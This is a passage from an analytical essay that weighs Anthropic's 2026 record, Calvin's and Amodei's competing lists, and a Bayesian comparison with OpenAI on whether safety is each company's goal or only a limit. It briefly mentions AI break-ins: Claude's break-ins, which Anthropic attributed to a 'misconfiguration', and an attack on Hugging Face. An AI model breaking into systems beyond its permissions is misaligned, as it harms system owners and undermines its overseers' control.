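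| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Keep powerful chips from strengthening China's military | Revenue for American chipmakers | Approved about 880,000 H200-class chips by May 2026 | Revenue, though few chips arrived |
| United States | Stop China from getting the most advanced chips indirectly | Avoid a trade war; protect sales | Restricted overseas data centres in November 2026 | Security, after six months of delay |
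| United States | Manage AI's dangers | Freedom for American developers | Voluntary accord and a task force | Freedom for developers |
| United States | Global dominance in AI | Military control over suppliers | Excluded Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain | Control |
| United Kingdom | Safe frontier AI | Growth | Kept funding the institute; introduced no frontier AI bill by the end of 2025 | Safety in testing, growth in lawmaking |
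| European Union | Protect health, safety and rights | Lower costs and workable rules | Delayed high-risk duties by 12 to 16 months | Lower costs and workability, for now |
| China | A large AI industry | Control over political speech | Narrowed the 2023 rules but kept censorship | Control over content, growth elsewhere |

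## Weighing a whole record: the dispute over Anthropic in October 2026

When a government approves a chip sale, it shows which of two aims it put first on that occasion. Judging an organisation as a whole means weighing many such decisions, which rarely all support the same conclusion. In an exchange on X in October 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive and a critic of the company each drew up a list.

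The critic was Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI. Hashim reports that Anthropic's leaked federal bill had made him "viscerally angry". On October 19 he wrote that the company's explanation was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. He asked what kind of company Anthropic is and named nine acts that he thought were at odds with its stated aims. Amodei replied on October 21 with nine others, which he called costly to Anthropic and good for safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out both lists, which are shown below and are not matched point by point.

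| Calvin's list | Amodei's list |
| --- | --- |
| Set up a team to design its own chips | Helped to pass California's SB 53 |
| Made computing deals worth $500 billion | Put very strict biology safeguards on its models |
| Let Claude "lead" 26% of AI development tasks | Delayed the general release of Mythos |
| Spent heavily on computing power to speed up AI research | Argued in a June essay that government should be able to block models |
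| Gave up its promise to pause alone | Refused the Pentagon's terms |
| Wrote a weaker framework for legal compliance, with nothing binding on internal use | Supported chip export controls |
| Told Congress that Claude's break-ins came from a "misconfiguration", not misaligned goals, and later walked this back | Stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies |
| Commented that "you can't do safety from second place" | Published long reports on its models and their risks |
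| Circulated the draft bill | Planned to give 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund |

Amodei said the first four of Calvin's items were ordinary business that predated his September call to slow down. He defended the new pause policy and the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility. He took responsibility for the last three items and agreed that Anthropic could have handled them better.

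Amodei also wrote that his list far outweighs Calvin's, but neither list is a fair sample. Suppose a company makes 100 decisions a year in which safety and revenue conflict. It might choose safety in 40 of them if it cares a great deal about safety and in 15 if it cares much less. Either company could list nine decisions that favored safety, and its critics could list nine that favored revenue. Each act should instead be weighed by how unlikely it would have been for a company with different goals.

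### Safety as a goal or as a limit

Few people doubt that Anthropic wants to lead, or that it cares about safety to some degree. The dispute is over whether safety is its *goal* or a *limit*. If safety is the goal, Anthropic wants to lead because it thinks this will make AI safer, and would give up its lead if that did more good. If safety is a limit, Anthropic wants to lead regardless, but keeps to some minimum standard.

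A company that treats safety as a limit and one that treats it as the goal would behave alike much of the time. The first would still refuse to sell a model that might help someone kill thousands of people, and the second would still limit how much business it gave up for safety. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's scaling policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that companies should seek "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain".

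| How well the acts separate the two | Acts | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardly at all | Chip team, computing deals, research led by Claude, computing power for research, export controls | Both kinds of company want to stay ahead |
| Slightly | SB 53, June essay, published reports, share gift, dropped pause pledge, compliance framework, letter to Congress, "second place" comment | The act cost little, or a company with either aim had a good reason for it |
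| Better | Mythos delay, biology safeguards, Pentagon refusal, lost Chinese sales, draft bill | Anthropic gave up revenue, or passed up a chance to ask for strong rules |

The computing deals are the biggest item on Calvin's list and among the least informative, since either kind of company needs chips. They will matter more if Anthropic has to choose between delaying a dangerous model and earning the money to pay for those chips.

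Forgone revenue is better evidence if the loss was real and the company expected it. Amodei wrote in an earlier statement that there were "products we will not build and risks we will not take", so Anthropic at least expected to turn some business away. The Pentagon had also stated its penalty before Anthropic refused. But Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* reports that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the following days. That gain weakens the refusal as evidence only if Anthropic expected it.

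Other costs on Amodei's list are harder to establish. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026) notes that Amodei gave no figure for the revenue lost to the Mythos delay. It also reports that an August update cut the number of biology-related requests passed to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, so the safeguards now cost the company less than they did at launch. Shareholders had not yet approved the 5% gift when Amodei listed it. The gift is also better evidence of a wish to share the gains from AI than of a willingness to slow down.

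Mowshowitz agrees that the acts on Amodei's list came at substantial cost and doesn't think any of them were "nefarious schemes". But he thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations, some of them not obvious to the public, forced Anthropic to act. Where he is right, we can infer little from the cost, because a company that treats safety as a limit would have incurred it too.

### Combining four items

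Suppose an observer starts at 50:50 between the two hypotheses and considers four of the 18 acts. The probabilities are invented.

| Act | Probability if safety is the goal | Probability if safety is a limit | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing deals | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Mythos delay | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Biology safeguards | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Draft bill | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

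The Mythos delay gets a modest ratio because a cyberattack by a customer could have hurt Anthropic more than the wait did. The biology safeguards get a higher one because they keep driving customers away. The draft bill counts against Anthropic, but it had some strong provisions, and the company had reason to fear a hostile administration.

If the four acts are independent, the observer multiplies the ratios:

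1 × 1.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 1.5.

Odds of 1.5 to 1 put the probability that safety is the goal at 60%.

The delay and the biology safeguards probably aren't independent, though. Both stop customers from misusing a model, and a company that fears being blamed for a catastrophe would want both. They also draw on similar work. Karnofsky writes that some of the skills Anthropic developed while building its filters against weapons misuse would help against other kinds of misuse.

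So the observer should ask how likely the biology safeguards were, given that Anthropic was the kind of company that would delay Mythos. Say 0.9 if safety is the goal and 0.75 if it is a limit. The ratio for the safeguards falls from 2 to 1.2, and the total becomes

1 × 1.5 × 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.9,

or 47%. This one correction moves the estimate by 13 points and takes it below half.

Critics can make the same mistake. The first four items on Calvin's list belong to one plan to build stronger models quickly. If a critic gave each item a ratio of 0.8 and multiplied them, the estimate would fall from 50% to 29%. Counting the plan once would lower it only to 44%.

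The draft bill affects the estimate even more than the correction for dependence does. An observer who thinks a company with safety as its goal would hardly ever circulate such a bill might lower the probability of its doing so from 0.2 to 0.1, and the corrected estimate would drop to 31%. Another who accepts that the draft left out much of what Anthropic wanted might raise that probability to 0.3, which would bring the estimate to 57%. Amodei's November outline dropped several of the provisions critics disliked most, so it should raise the estimate, though it would have raised it more if it had come before the backlash.

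### The race to the top

Amodei's broader reply to Calvin was that many of the acts Calvin criticised follow from Anthropic's long-standing strategy, the "race to the top". As Amodei explained it in November, this means getting other developers to copy responsible practices, rather than building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Besides competing with them for recruits, Anthropic publishes safety techniques that they can adopt and risk analyses that help the public judge the whole industry. Hashim adds that Anthropic has long presented its position at the frontier as a way to take part in policy discussions in Washington.

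The comment that "you can't do safety from second place" goes further than Amodei does. He writes that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, but less powerfully. So the question is whether the extra influence a company gains by leading justifies speeding up the race.

Anthropic trailed OpenAI in 2023 when it had its best-known success, publishing a safety framework, and other developers followed. The idea came partly from outside the industry, through METR, which needed a developer to try it. This history suggests that a company has to be a serious competitor to set an example but doesn't have to be first.

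A lead does help a developer show restraint. Holding back Mythos gave defenders a head start only because nobody else was selling anything similar. But the head start was short. Constantin reports that by October Anthropic thought a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

Some people have concluded that they can do more from outside the companies. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and that he was leaving to join METR. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, urged researchers who put safety first to leave those companies. Such departures don't refute Amodei, since outside evaluators still depend on companies for access and on people inside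 to act on their findings.

#### What could count against it

A company can use this argument to excuse almost anything that keeps it ahead. Its defenders should therefore be able to say what conduct would count against it:

- Anthropic has a clear lead and sees serious danger, but won't spend much of the lead on safety.
- Rivals copy its retreats more readily than its safeguards.
- It asks Washington for weaker rules than lawmakers have already proposed.
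- It can't show that its next model is safe, and carries on regardless.

Anthropic came closest to failing on lobbying, where its October draft was weaker in important ways than the FRONTIER Act. The record on copying by rivals is mixed, because they followed both Anthropic's safety framework and its retreat from the pause pledge.

Anthropic has begun to give up some of its lead by waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build better ones. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reports that Amodei thought in September that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the wait hopelessly inadequate and supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude remain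 before a critical point. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, less than a quarter of a year. The 60- to 90-day waits that Amodei wants in law would total 360 to 540 days, much closer to his target. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because researchers can keep working with older models during each wait.

Whether Anthropic would carry on without a good safety argument is the hardest point to check. Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say what would convince him. If he named a test result that would, outsiders could hold him to it.

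### Good motives and good enough

Mowshowitz calls Anthropic "a frustrating company". He admires its bold stands and thinks its safety culture is relatively strong but still inadequate. In his view, a company can be the best option available and still not be good enough. He thinks Anthropic could make AI safe if doing so mostly takes competence and care, but that things look grim for everyone if the problem is much harder.

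Much of the other criticism is also about whether Anthropic is doing enough, rather than what it wants. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* calls Amodei's plan to seek transparency first and binding rules later a gamble, given the dangers he describes. Amodei writes in his June essay that Anthropic was more cautious earlier because policymakers were hard to persuade before AI had dramatic effects, so it mostly sought measures that would keep options open. Benton thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face partly through luck. If so, its better record on accidents is weak evidence of better motives.

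Hashim comes closer to judging motives. He thinks the draft bill reads like business interests winning out over safety, but he also traces it to a company trying to protect itself from a capricious government, which a company might do whether it put business or safety first.

### The same test for OpenAI

According to 凤凰网, Calvin argued that Anthropic's employees would have treated the nine things on his list as proof of greed if OpenAI had done them. An observer can guard against such a double standard by giving the same act the same ratio whoever does it, unless the circumstances differ. OpenAI's record contains rough counterparts to the four acts in the Anthropic example.

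| Act | Probability if safety is the goal | Probability if safety is a limit | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing deals | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Five-week hold on its largest training run | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Support for a bill limiting liability for critical harms | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Both probabilities for the hold are high because almost any developer would have felt pressure to stop after the Hugging Face break-in. If the acts are independent, the ratios multiply to 1 and the estimate stays at 50%. But they may not be independent, because OpenAI shelved its model two months after the break-in, when it still needed to look careful. If, given the hold, the shelving had a probability of 0.7 under one hypothesis and 0.6 under the other, the estimate falls to 44%.

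That is three points below Anthropic's corrected figure, a gap far too small to mean anything when the inputs are guesses. Fortune (2026) likewise described both companies as struggling to balance safety against competition while they prepared to sell shares. It reported that the model OpenAI began training on August 28, the day the hold ended, was significantly more powerful than Astra.

Adding one more act for each company widens the gap between them. If Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms gets a ratio of 1.5, the estimate for Anthropic rises to 57%. If OpenAI's refusals to give its superalignment team more computing power get a ratio of 0.5, the estimate for OpenAI falls to 28%. But those refusals date from 2023 and 2024, so most of the gap depends on how well OpenAI's conduct then predicts what it would do now.
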